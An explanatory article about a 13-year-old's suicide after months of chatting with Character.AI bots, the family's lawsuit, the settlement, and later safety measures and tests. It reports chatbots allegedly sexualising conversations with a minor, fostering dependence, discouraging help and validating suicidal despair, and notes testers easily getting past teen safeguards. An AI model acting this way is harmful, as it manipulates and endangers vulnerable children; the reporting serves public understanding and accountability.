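# Juliana Peralta's death and her family's claims against Character.AI

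## Juliana Peralta's death and how her family found the chats

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on November 8, 2023. In the last weeks of her life, she talked to chatbots on Character.AI without her parents' knowledge. The app lets people chat with AI characters, most of them created by other users. Juliana told one of these chatbots, Hero, that she was thinking of suicide. In September 2025, her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, Inc., along with its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two sides settled in January 2026, and no court ruled on who was responsible for Juliana's death.

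Most of what the public knows about Juliana's last months comes from Montoya, who has given interviews and testified before Colorado legislators. Some comes from the complaint that opened the parents' lawsuit. The complaint gives only their side, and its claims were never tested at trial. Reporters have also read about 300 pages of Juliana's chats, first for The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) and then for CBS News' 60 Minutes article *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025).

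Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

### Who Juliana was

Juliana was an eighth grader on the honor roll who loved anime, art and music. She belonged to the National Junior Honor Society and was "all about trying everything," Montoya told CBS News for *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. Montoya also called her a theater kid in a later interview for the network's *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children*.

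Juliana was still childlike in some ways. Less than a year before her death, she had moved out of a pink bedroom with Disney princesses on the walls. The plan was to take the princesses down, but when Montoya began to peel off a sticker, Juliana panicked, stuck it back on and said she didn't think she was ready, so the princesses stayed up.

Her teachers' opinion of Juliana is known only through Montoya, who told The Washington Post that she had got used to their calls. In sixth grade a teacher called to praise Juliana for rescuing a friend from bullies, and in eighth grade for helping a substitute teacher in distress. Juliana died near the start of eighth grade, so the second call must have come around the time her parents were finding her harder to reach, though it seems she still acted like herself at school.

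She had suffered from mild anxiety, her parents told 60 Minutes, but they thought she was doing well.

### What Character.AI was in 2023

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021, as Fortune (2026) recounts. At Google they had directed the researchers who built LaMDA, a language model for conversation, according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Lets Users Chat with Wide Variety of Characters*. They left, by 60 Minutes' account, after Google executives judged their chatbot prototype not yet safe to release to the public. Shazeer took a different view of the timing. In a 2023 interview he said that the moment was now, "not in five years when we solve all the problems." (Google hired both men back in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology, a deal that became part of the argument over Google's own liability.)

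The service opened to the public around autumn 2022. In March 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and on May 24 it released its app for iPhones and Android phones. People downloaded the app more than two million times in its first week, according to Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023). ETCentric reported 1.7 million downloads in less than a week, compared with half a million for ChatGPT's app in its first six days. Juliana downloaded the Character.AI app about three months after its release.

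Character.AI users create a character by giving it a personality and a background, according to a guide to the app from Hwb, the Welsh government's online platform for schools. They can base it on a real person or a fictional figure, or invent someone, and other users can then talk to it too. The company's AI writes the replies, keeps to the character's manner and carries over information from recent chats. Hwb's guide describes a later version of the app, but Axios reported in June 2023 that anyone could create a character or chat with one, and gave Billie Eilish and Napoleon Bonaparte as examples.

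Hero imitates a character in the video game Omori. It is one of millions of chatbots on the app, and a company spokesperson told the Post that users had made almost all of them. Users supply a character's persona but not its replies, so Juliana's parents argued that the company was the author of what Hero wrote to her.

The Post called Character.AI the best-known app for AI companions, which are chatbots built for conversation, role-play or company more than for practical tasks. Users of these apps can spend hours on them each day, according to data from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. In 2023 Character.AI had no crisis pop-up to direct users who wrote about suicide or self-harm to a helpline. The company added one around October 2024, almost a year after Juliana died.

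Juliana's parents later alleged that chatbots on Character.AI had drawn her into sexual conversations, but a parent who looked up the app in the summer of 2023 would have found little to worry about. Axios told readers that a romantic or erotic relationship with a character was the one thing a user could not have. The company told the Post that the app was rated 12+ in Apple's App Store that August, and with that rating Juliana did not need a parent's approval to download it.

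Accounts of the rating in Google's store differ slightly. CBS News reported that both Google and Apple had rated the app for children 12 and up. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the law firm that represented Juliana's parents, objected in its announcement of the suit to a Google Play rating that presented the app as safe for children "as young as 13." Google responded that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in its store, according to Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer* for CNN. Juliana was old enough to use the app under either rating. By September 2025, Apple's rating had risen to 17+ according to CBS News, or 18+ according to the Post, while Google's store listed the app as "Teen."

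The company's rules probably would not have kept her out either. A 2026 copy of its terms of service from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, sets the minimum age at 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. If the 2023 terms had the same threshold for Americans, Juliana was just old enough. The age of 13 comes from a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

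The app also did little to check users' ages, at least by 2025. Shelby Knox, a researcher at the nonprofit Parents Together, posed as a child on Character.AI that year and told 60 Minutes that the app asked for neither a parent's permission nor an ID. Her test came two years after Juliana signed up, so it is only indirect evidence of how the app worked in 2023. But Juliana had no need to get around an age check, because the app's store rating already allowed 13-year-olds like her.

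### August to November 2023

Juliana began using Character.AI "in or around August 2023," according to the complaint, quoted in NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter’s Suicide* (2025). Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*, drawing on the same lawsuit, reports that she died less than three months after opening her account. If so, she opened it after August 8.

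60 Minutes found that her early messages to Hero were about trouble with friends and difficult classes. She felt left out of her group of friends. Hero was probably not the first chatbot she talked to. Montoya told Colorado legislators that sexual conversations elsewhere on the app had left her daughter ashamed, and that she then turned to "a new chatbot," in which she confided her suicidal thoughts. The Post's description of less than three months of chatting with Hero may therefore slightly overstate the time, since those three months also had to include the earlier conversations.

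At home, Juliana's parents saw her become more distant. She was quieter, on her phone a lot, and moodier with her mother. "I just chalked it up to growing up," Montoya told CBS News. Juliana's grades suffered. According to the summary of the complaint in International Business Times UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*, she also became withdrawn at the dinner table and eventually had trouble sleeping because the bots messaged her whenever she stopped responding.

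Most of these signs would be familiar to many parents of 13-year-olds. Montoya thought Juliana was texting friends on her phone, which looks the same from across a room as typing to a chatbot.

As precautions, the family charged its devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya occasionally looked through the apps on Juliana's phone. Both parents told 60 Minutes that they had monitored their daughter's life carefully, online and off, and had never heard of Character.AI.

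The hallway rule is a little hard to reconcile with the complaint's statement that messages from the bots made Juliana lose sleep, since a phone in the hallway should not disturb anyone in bed. She may not always have followed the rule, or using the app in the evening may have been enough to disturb her sleep. The published accounts don't make this clear. There is some support for the claim that the app sent her messages unprompted. Her parents told CBS, in an interview Futurism also covered, that her phone was still getting notifications from Character.AI two years after her death. But those notifications were for an idle account in 2025, so they don't show how often, or at what hour, messages arrived in October 2023.

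Juliana posted a few times about her mental health on TikTok and on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. One of the posts appeared to refer to suicide. Montoya did not see any of them until long afterwards.

By then, Montoya had noticed her daughter struggling with what seemed to be common adolescent problems, and she had made an appointment with a therapist. Juliana told Hero about the appointment, and the transcripts include a reply advising her to go.

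According to the complaint, Juliana wrote to one of the bots in October about planning her suicide. Nobody in her family knew. Montoya knew only about Juliana's anxiety, bad mood and slipping schoolwork, and an appointment in mid-November must have seemed soon enough for those. Montoya later said her daughter had needed immediate hospitalization, but she could judge that only after reading the chats.

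Montoya last saw Juliana alive in her daughter's room, where she brushed Juliana's hair aside and kissed her. The next morning, Montoya knocked on the bedroom door, got no answer, went in and found that Juliana had taken her own life. It was just after Halloween, about a week before the therapist's appointment.

### How the family found the chats

Police officers who came to the house noted in their report that Character.AI was open on Juliana's phone. The family did not receive the report until six months after her death, which would have been about May 2024. Montoya did not know the app. She associated its name with the Disney characters and anime her daughter liked, and did not look into it further.

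Anthony May, the founder of a company called Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise devices and apps, and that closer supervision would have been appropriate once it was clear that Juliana needed help from outside the home. That is a fair point in general, and a more thorough search of the phone in October 2023 might well have turned up the app. But Montoya was not alarmed even when she saw the app's name in a police report about her daughter's death. Finding the icon on a home screen earlier, with a 12+ rating, would hardly have alarmed her more, and she would have had to open the app and read the conversations to see the problem.

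In May 2024, there was also no public case that could have alerted the family to the significance of the name Character.AI. The first lawsuit by a family linking a death to Character.AI came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A mother in New York, whose family later sued on the same day as Juliana's parents, read about Setzer in late 2024 and cut off her daughter's access to the app. Montoya, whose daughter had died a year earlier, did not make the connection.

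She came to it indirectly in 2025. She first discovered Juliana's posts on Discord and TikTok, then went for help to the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that had brought wrongful-death and product-liability suits against Meta and Snap. At that stage her focus was social media, and a chatbot had not yet come up.

Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the firm, told the Post that the posts did not stand out. She and Montoya then looked through Juliana's handwritten notebooks, and she noticed that they resembled notes Setzer had made before his death, including a phrase that both teenagers had written repeatedly. Her firm also represented Garcia, so she was one of the few people who could have spotted the resemblance. The police had noticed the phrase too, and according to the complaint, their report explained it as a reference to an idea that circulates in some online forums. The report,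 which the family received in 2024, therefore included both the app and the phrase, but connecting them took someone who knew the Florida case.

Finally, a consultant came to Montoya's house and helped her retrieve the conversations from the Character.AI app on Juliana's phone. The chats with Hero alone ran to more than 300 pages in less than three months.

Montoya told the Post that the app was the only place where Juliana was saying that she wanted to take her life. "Only" may be slightly too strong, because one of the social media posts appears to have touched on suicide as well. But that was a single ambiguous post, while she made dozens of statements about suicide to Hero, none of which her family saw until 2025.

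The Post does not give the month Montoya learned of the chats, but it was between January 2025 and mid-September, when she and Peralta filed their suit. That was 14 to 22 months after Juliana's death.

Later reports describe this more briefly and give the police a larger role. The 60 Minutes article says officers searched the phone after Juliana's death and found the app open to a "romantic" conversation, then describes Montoya reviewing the chat records. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) says "a forensic analysis of her phone by law enforcement" revealed the chats to the family. The law firm's announcement shortens a different step, saying "investigators" found the journal entries that resembled Setzer's. The Post says Marquez-Garrett noticed the resemblance while reading the notebooks with Montoya.

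The 60 Minutes version is compatible with the Post's. Officers may well have seen which conversation was on the screen, and the article leaves out the months that followed. NPR's version is harder to reconcile with the Post's. If the police had extracted the chats and shown them to the family, Montoya would have had no reason to wonder about the app's name in 2024 and wouldn't have needed a consultant in 2025. The Post published its account first, names the lawyer who made the connection, and is the only one of these reports to explain why nearly two years passed between Juliana's death and the lawsuit. Someone who read only the shorter versions could easily conclude that her parents learned about the chats within days and then waited to sue.

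## What the parents' lawsuit alleged

Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta blamed their daughter's death on the design of Character.AI. They alleged that the company and its founders, with Google's help, knowingly built chatbots that won children's trust and kept them talking. They also alleged that the app took no action when Juliana told its chatbots she was planning suicide.

### The filing and the deadline

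The parents sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet in the federal district court for Colorado. The Social Media Victims Law Center and McKool Smith represented them. They sued both for themselves and as Juliana's successors, so that they could bring claims that would have been hers as well as their own. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* counted it as the third wrongful death suit over a chatbot, after the Garcia suit and an August 2025 case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

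The parents almost certainly filed their lawsuit on Monday, September 15, 2025, the date in the docket entry, Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025) summarized the Colorado complaints that afternoon, Denver time. However, the Social Media Victims Law Center announced on September 16 that it had filed the suit "today," together with two others. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported filings on both days, and the Tuesday one was a New York case, which Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) lists under September 16. The firm's announcement also swaps the parents' surnames, calling them Cynthia Peralta and William Montoya.

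Juliana's parents sued 54 days before the deadline for a wrongful death claim, which was November 8, 2025. Colorado gives families two years from the date of death to file such a claim, whatever legal theory it relies on, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Statute of Limitations for Wrongful Death Claims*. Negligence and most other injury claims have the same two-year limit, according to the statute's text in Justia's *General limitation of actions* (2024), though the starting date for those can differ.

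Much of the two years had passed before Montoya saw the chats. If the search had taken two months longer, the parents would have needed a court to find a reason to extend the deadline.

### How the design allegedly led to her death

The parents argued that the app harmed Juliana while working as its makers intended. At each step of the argument, they or their lawyers pointed to something the company had chosen to build or leave out.

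The theory starts with chatbots that imitate people by using emojis, typos and emotional language. The law firm called this programming deceptive because it led children to depend on software as they would on a friend. The firm also blamed the free access and the familiar characters, from anime, Harry Potter and Marvel among others, which children trust before they start chatting. The point about familiar characters fits Juliana well, since she was an anime fan and confided in a video game character.

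The parents alleged that the chatbots then gave Juliana reasons to come back. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US*, a reprint of a Denver Post story, quotes several of the bots' messages from the complaint. One bot told her that it could not live without her, then asked for a secret and promised to keep it. Another offered to listen whenever she needed it. The parents also complained about the messages she received when she stopped replying. They alleged that within a few weeks she was "harmfully dependent" on the app.

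Megan Garcia gave a fuller list of the features alleged to produce this dependence when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day after the parents filed. Garcia (2025) named human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrors and validates a child's emotions, encouragement to have long conversations, and a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of the child. She made a general case against chatbot companies, so her testimony is not evidence of what happened to Juliana. But the same law firm represented both families, and the theory is recognizably the same.

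The parents also alleged, in a passage that Gold quotes, that the defendants had cut Juliana off from family and friends "by design, and for market share." As Futurism reports the claim, the chatbot persuaded her that it was "better than human friends" and discouraged her from seeking help. The alleged motive rests on the fact that a user who prefers the chatbot to her friends spends more time on the app. Garcia made the point more bluntly when she told senators that children's emotional dependence "means market dominance."

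The parents' own account complicates this step. According to Engadget's summary, they said Juliana turned to the chatbot after feeling isolated by her friends, so at least some of the isolation came first. That would not necessarily have defeated the claim, because people who sue over an injury don't usually have to show that the defendant was its only cause. A lonely 13-year-old is also arguably the user for whom such a product is most dangerous. But the parents would still have had to distinguish the app's effect on Juliana's friendships from problems that already existed.

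The complaint also described sexual conversations and said they continued after Juliana told a bot to stop. Her parents called this sexual abuse and wrote that in any other setting, such messages to a girl her age would have led to a criminal investigation. They blamed the material used to build the company's AI, arguing, according to MLex, that obscene responses were inherent in the app's "underlying data and design." If the fault lay in the underlying model, the fact that users had written the characters' personas would not help the company much.

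According to the complaint, Juliana then began talking about suicide, telling Hero "almost daily" that she was contemplating self-harm. The parents alleged that the defendants failed to direct her to help, tell her parents, report her plan to the authorities, or end the conversation. They also alleged that Hero made matters worse by validating her despair, as Parvez recounts in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*.

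Some of those four failures would have been easier to avoid than others. A crisis pop-up is a simple feature, which the company later added, and ending a conversation is not much harder. To alert a parent, though, the company would have needed to know who the parent was, and to alert the police it would probably have needed staff to review messages. The parents' case was therefore strongest on the pop-up, although that is also the mildest of the four measures, and a child can close it and keep typing.

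The last step in the parents' theory, from the chats to Juliana's death, has the least support. The law firm said that Juliana appeared to have believed she could exist in the reality Character.AI had created, and based this on the phrase that she and Sewell Setzer had both written. *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) explains the phrase in much the same way. But the police had traced it to an idea in online forums, where Juliana could have come across it. The parents could have dropped this part of the theory and still argued that the app deepened her distress and kept her family from seeing it.

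### What each claim would have required

According to Batt and Dinçer, two lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, all three suits the firm filed that week allege strict product liability, negligence, "other torts, including intentional infliction of emotional distress," and violations of state laws on deceptive business practices. The firm had made similar claims in Texas in December 2024. The title page of that complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), lists strict liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and a request for a court order against the same five defendants.

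Product liability law requires those who make or sell a defective product to pay for the harm it causes. Under strict product liability in Colorado, a company has to pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, no matter how careful the company was, according to the legal information site LegalFix. The parents relied on two kinds of defect. A design defect is a fault in the product's design, rather than in how one copy was made. Failure to warn means that a seller did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about.

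The difference is clearer in a case about an ordinary machine before the US District Court for the District of Colorado, which also received the Montoya suit. A woman injured three fingers in the blades of a plant-trimming machine and brought a single strict liability claim with two theories. She argued that the machine's design was unreasonably dangerous because it had no protective guard, and that nobody had warned her of the risk.

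Juliana's parents alleged that the app lacked safeguards that would have stopped the sexual messages and responded to the suicidal ones. To win on design, they would have had to show that the app was unreasonably dangerous without those safeguards and that their absence contributed to her death. Evidence that a safer version was practical would have helped a great deal. In the Garcia suit, the law firm had argued that Character.AI could make its product much safer for minors at little or no extra cost. The later crisis pop-up gives that argument some support, at least for one feature. The parents would also have had to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, which was still an open question in most of the country.

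JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) includes the argument that applying strict liability to AI could leave society worse off by discouraging systems that do far more good than harm. This objection is stronger for AI in general than for this case. The parents also claimed negligence, which, unlike strict liability, depended on how careful the company had been.

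The failure to warn claim looks harder. Montoya and Peralta had never heard of Character.AI while Juliana was alive, so it is not clear where they would have seen a warning. If the warning had been addressed to Juliana, a 13-year-old would have had to judge a risk to her own mental health. The most likely way for a warning to have made a difference was through the app store, where a higher age rating might have required a parent to approve the download. In that case, Montoya would at least have known that the app was on the phone.

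To prove negligence, the parents would have had to show that the defendants owed Juliana a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful company would have, and so caused her harm. Anthony May of Need An Attorney told NTD that courts can hold companies to a duty "that mirrors what a reasonable human would owe" in the circumstances. Under that standard, the parents could have asked what a responsible adult would do on hearing a child talk about suicide almost every day, and the company could have answered that no adult was listening. A jury would then have had to decide whether it was careless to give children a chatbot to confide in without a person involved. The answer would have depended on what the company knew about its users in 2023.

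Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a much harder claim to win. The plaintiffs must show that the defendants' conduct was so extreme that a decent society would not tolerate it, and that the defendants meant to cause severe distress or recklessly ignored the chance of it. Poor safety engineering would not normally be enough, which may be why the complaints accuse the defendants in such strong terms. One of the three, quoted by Bloomberg Law, alleges that the programmers designed the app "in a manner that would abuse and molest children" and then walked away a billion dollars richer. A jury that believed this could have found the conduct outrageous, but without internal documents showing what the designers knew or intended, the allegation is largely unsupported.

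To prove their consumer deception claim, the parents would have had to show that the defendants misled consumers in the course of business and that this caused harm. They mainly alleged that the defendants had presented the app as safe for children of 12 or 13.

Batt and Dinçer's list does not include a separate count for sexual abuse, though it leaves some of the "other torts" unnamed. The sexual messages could have supported several of the claims, as a sign of defective design, as a failure of care, and as the most obvious example of outrageous conduct. The parents could also use them to argue that the app had injured Juliana whether or not it caused her death.

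Unlike the other claims, a wrongful death claim depends on another wrong. Colorado's statute, in the copy published by Alliance for HOPE, a group that supports abuse survivors, applies when someone's "wrongful act, neglect, or default" causes a death and the injured person could have sued over it if she had lived. Juliana's parents would have had to prove first that she had a valid claim of her own, such as negligence or defective design, and then that the same wrong caused her death. A jury could have accepted the first part and rejected the second.

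### The claims against the founders and Google

Founders are not normally personally liable for their company's wrongs, so the parents had to accuse Shazeer and De Freitas of personal wrongdoing. The law firm alleged that the two had knowingly designed and marketed a predatory technology aimed at children. Their dispute with Google executives over the safety of their earlier prototype gave this allegation some support. It suggests they had heard the safety concerns, but doesn't show that they expected a chatbot to harm a child in the way the parents described.

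The parents alleged that Google was "effectively a co-creator" of a defective product because Character.AI was designed on Google's "architecture and infrastructure" and Google had funded it directly. They also alleged that Google had invested despite knowing about the possible dangers.

The best-known link between Google and Character.AI is their August 2024 deal, which Michigan Public (2024) reported as worth nearly $3 billion. The deal might show how much Google valued the technology, but it cannot have contributed to Juliana's death, which happened nine months earlier. The parents therefore needed to prove that Google's support before the deal was substantial. They had some reason for optimism, because the judge in the Garcia suit had already let a claim go forward that Google aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, as the Tech Justice Law Project notes.

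The law firm also alleged that the app's Google Play rating was fraudulent. This accusation had nothing to do with how the AI was built, and it fits Juliana's case poorly. She seems to have downloaded the app from Apple's store, since BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm* links her download to Apple's 12+ rating, and her parents did not sue Apple. They also had not relied on any rating, because they did not know the app existed. The accusation makes more sense in the suits the firm filed alongside theirs.

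### The suits for "Nina" and "T.S."

Nina, a pseudonym, was a 15-year-old from Saratoga County, New York. Her mother believed that Nina was using Character.AI for creative writing and that the app was safe for children as young as 12. According to the complaint, chatbots posing as characters from children's books drew Nina into sexual role-play, and another told her that her mother was mistreating her. When her parents' time limit was about to lock the app, Nina told a chatbot that she wanted to die, and the chatbot continued the conversation. Nina attempted suicide after her mother permanently blocked the app in December 2024. She survived, and the law firm says she is back to her old self and does not want to use the app again.

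Her suit alleged that the app's Google Play rating was fraudulent. A parent who looked up the app and was reassured by its rating is a much better plaintiff for that claim than one who had never heard of the app.

T.S. was a 13-year-old from northern Colorado. The firm places her in Larimer County and The Star in neighboring Weld County. She has a medical condition and needed a smartphone for apps that her life depended on, but her parents were wary of what else it might expose her to. They blocked internet access, vetted every app she asked for, and used Google Family Link, a service that lets parents limit screen time and control which apps a child can use. In August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI despite these controls and that its chatbots had held obscene conversations with her. They sued within weeks, on the same day as Juliana's parents.

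According to Gold, two of the three complaints alleged that Family Link had failed to protect the children and had led their parents to believe Character.AI was safe. Gold does not say which two. One must be T.S.'s, and the other is probably Nina's, since her parents had set time limits on the app. The precautions Juliana's parents have described did not include Family Link.

If the Montoya suit did not include the Family Link claim, Google's liability for Juliana's death depended almost entirely on its part in creating and funding the app. The other two suits may still have helped Juliana's parents indirectly by countering the obvious argument that they should have supervised her phone more closely, since T.S.'s parents had done about as much as any parent could.

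### What the parents asked for

Juliana's parents asked for damages and attorneys' fees, though news reports of the filing give no sum. They also asked the court to order the company to stop the harmful conduct and to limit how it collects and uses minors' data. The request about data fits the theory that the app's design caused harm, because a chatbot can use what a child has confided to hold her attention.

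Accounts differ on whether Juliana's parents also wanted Character.AI taken off the market. NTD reports that the Montoya complaint sought an order withdrawing the product until the company had corrected all the alleged safety defects. The Star mentions such a request only in T.S.'s suit. The same lawyers filed the two Colorado complaints on the same day, and the case numbers are consecutive, so quite likely both complaints contained the request and The Star quoted only one.

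The request to shut down the app was the most drastic. The complaint put the app's downloads at more than 10 million, CBS News reported, and the order would have closed it to adults as well as children. Under the wording of T.S.'s suit, quoted by The Star, the app would have stayed closed until the defendants could "establish" that its defects and dangers "are cured," which would have left the company to prove that its chatbots were safe.

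## How Character.AI and Google answered

Character.AI responded to the parents' accusations with condolences and a general account of its safety work, while Google denied any part in building the chatbots. Both companies spoke mainly through the press because the Colorado suit settled within months. Character.AI also kept changing the app, and by the end of 2025 it no longer allowed users who gave an age under 18 to have open-ended conversations like Juliana's with Hero.

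### The public statements

Shortly before the parents sued, spokesperson Cassie Lawrence told The Washington Post that Character.AI could not comment on potential litigation but had invested "substantial resources in Trust and Safety." The company then sent CBS News a longer statement about the suit. It offered Juliana's family its "deepest sympathies," said it invested "tremendous resources in our safety program," and mentioned its self-harm resources and features for minors. It also said it worked with outside experts, including ConnectSafely, an online safety organization that reviews new features before release. Montoya replied that condolences don't bring her daughter back.

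The statement gives no spending figure and describes the app as it was in September 2025, almost two years after Juliana's death. In December the company declined an interview with 60 Minutes but told CBS News in writing that "we have always prioritized safety for all users." But in 2023 the app had no crisis pop-up. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had offered that kind of help for years, according to the Post.

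Lawrence's point that users create almost all the characters could have helped the company argue that it only hosted other people's work. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened that state's own suit against Character.AI, alleges that the company made many of the chatbots itself, some for marketing campaigns and holidays. Both could be true, since a tiny share of millions of characters is still a lot. But the company also decided how much to check a user's character before other people could talk to it. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study by the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, researchers published a test chatbot that went live immediately, apparently without any safety review.

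Google spokesperson José Castañeda told CBS News that the two companies were "completely separate, unrelated" and that Google had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models. "Unrelated" is hard to accept as a description of 2025, because Google had rehired both founders in its 2024 deal with the startup. Fortune reported that by January 2026 one of them, Shazeer, was co-leading work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. The word better describes the months when Juliana used the app, before that deal, although her parents alleged that Google was already supporting the company then. In its December statement to 60 Minutes, Google called Character.AI "a separate company" but did not use the word "unrelated."

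Google also said that an outside body sets the ratings in its app store. That reasonably answers who chose the app's rating, but not whether the app was suitable for 13-year-olds.

### What the defendants filed in court

Press coverage of the Colorado case mentions no answer to the complaint or motion to dismiss, so the defendants probably filed neither, though only the full docket could confirm that. They had little time to respond, since the parents sued in mid-September 2025 and Law360 reported on January 7, 2026 that the companies had agreed to settle. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes motions to pause the cases in Colorado and three other states after the parties reached an agreement in principle.

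Character.AI had fought earlier suits harder. It moved to dismiss the Garcia suit in January 2025, according to the footnotes to Garcia's Senate testimony, and relied partly on a free speech defense. In Texas it pressed for arbitration, a private process outside the courts, according to Doe (2025), a mother who testified to the Senate anonymously. She said the company warned her family that refusing arbitration would mean years of appeals, then would not take part once the family filed for it. Hers is one side's account of a different case, but it suggests that Juliana's parents could have expected a long fight over whether a jury would hear their claims, and where.

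### Safety features added after November 2023

Character.AI introduced its main protections for teenagers between October 2024 and November 2025, all of them too late for Juliana.

- October 2024: The company announced the crisis pop-up, along with better filtering of inappropriate content, as described in TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. This was the day after Megan Garcia sued and more than 11 months after Juliana's death.
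- December 2024: The company gave users under 18 a separate AI model, meant to avoid romantic or suggestive replies. It also stopped them from editing a chatbot's replies to get around the filters, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Juliana had been dead for 13 months.
- March 2025: Teenagers could now have the app email a parent a weekly report of how long they had spent on it and with which characters. This came 16 months after her death.
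- October 29, 2025: The company limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and announced a new system for checking ages, ten days short of two years after her death.
- November 25, 2025: The company ended open-ended chat for users under 18, two years and 17 days after her death.

The weekly report comes closest to giving parents what Juliana's lacked, a sign that their child was talking to chatbots. But the teenager had to add the parent's email address, and ParentsTogether Action found that account setup did not include this option. A girl who was keeping the app from her parents would have been unlikely to sign them up. The report also covered time and characters, not the messages themselves. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) noted that parents otherwise had to spot the app on the phone or hear about it from their child.

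Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told Axios that he wanted the app to be both "engaging and safe." The parents argued that the features that made it engaging also made it dangerous for a child. The company moved partway toward that view when it announced the ban in October 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Better filters would not be enough if chatbot conversations could harm teenagers even without obscene or violent content.

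Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step." She told Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, that the company had not changed the features that make users, including adults, dependent. She also worried about cutting off teenagers who were already attached to a chatbot. A Berkeley bioethics professor shared that worry and asked California to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The worry had a basis in the case of Nina, who attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app. Lawrence told KQED that the company had consulted experts, reduced chat time in stages, and given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources.

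### How the app checked ages

Until late 2025, Character.AI mostly took users' word for their age, and ParentsTogether Action found that a child could open an adult account. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers four companion chatbot services, including Character.AI, from July to September 2025. None had robust age checks, but Character.AI was the only one that directed users to help when it detected talk of self-harm.

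The system Character.AI announced in October 2025 estimates a user's age from the kinds of characters they talk to and other data from the app or outside companies, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, techyes' copy of a report by The Verge. The company said it would run new and existing users through the system and move anyone flagged as a minor to the teen version. The outside firm Persona handled verification.

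PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in late November the age check covered only accounts in the United States. eSafety's guide for Australian families shows that the ban also applied abroad, where it must have depended largely on the age that users gave. The company estimated that the ban would affect about 10% of its 20 million users, but this figure probably left out children who had claimed to be adults.

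Internet Matters' *What is Character AI?*, a guide for parents, describes a stricter check that requires a selfie, and sometimes further proof of age, for open-ended chat. This may be a later version of the system, because reporters got past the check with little trouble in December 2025.

### What happened when people tested the safeguards

The crisis pop-up had problems early on. Soon after the Garcia suit, Futurism's reporters found many chatbots on the app devoted to suicide, some of which claimed to offer mental health support. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one character acted offended when the reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. Common Sense Media later reported in *AI Companions Decoded* that its testers had easily got around the app's protections for teenagers.

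ParentsTogether Action ran the most detailed test, with another advocacy group, Heat Initiative, before the under-18 ban. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They registered four at their stated ages and the 12-year-old as 13, the youngest age the app accepted. The child most like Juliana was "Emma," a lonely 13-year-old who liked anime and had depression.

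The researchers picked ten popular chatbots for each child and talked to each one for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five minutes. They dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and had longer conversations with the remaining 26. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful interactions, roughly one every four and a half minutes. They counted each chatbot reply with harmful content as one interaction, regardless of its length.

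| Type of harm | Interactions logged |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

An ordinary child might not have met harmful replies this often. The researchers kept the most responsive chatbots and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and a single bad conversation could add dozens of replies to the count. They also worked for groups that campaign on children's safety. But they published their transcripts, so anyone who doubts the count can check it. Even if half of the 296 sexual interactions were debatable, the rest would be far too many for accounts that Character.AI knew belonged to minors. The interactions took place eight months after the company introduced a model designed to prevent them.

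Some of the findings also resemble what Juliana's parents alleged. When the researchers took breaks, many chatbots sent messages urging them to come back, and some claimed to feel abandoned. All the adults running the test said they felt some compulsion to chat longer than they meant to. This makes the parents' description of the app more believable, though the researchers used a version about two years newer than Juliana's.

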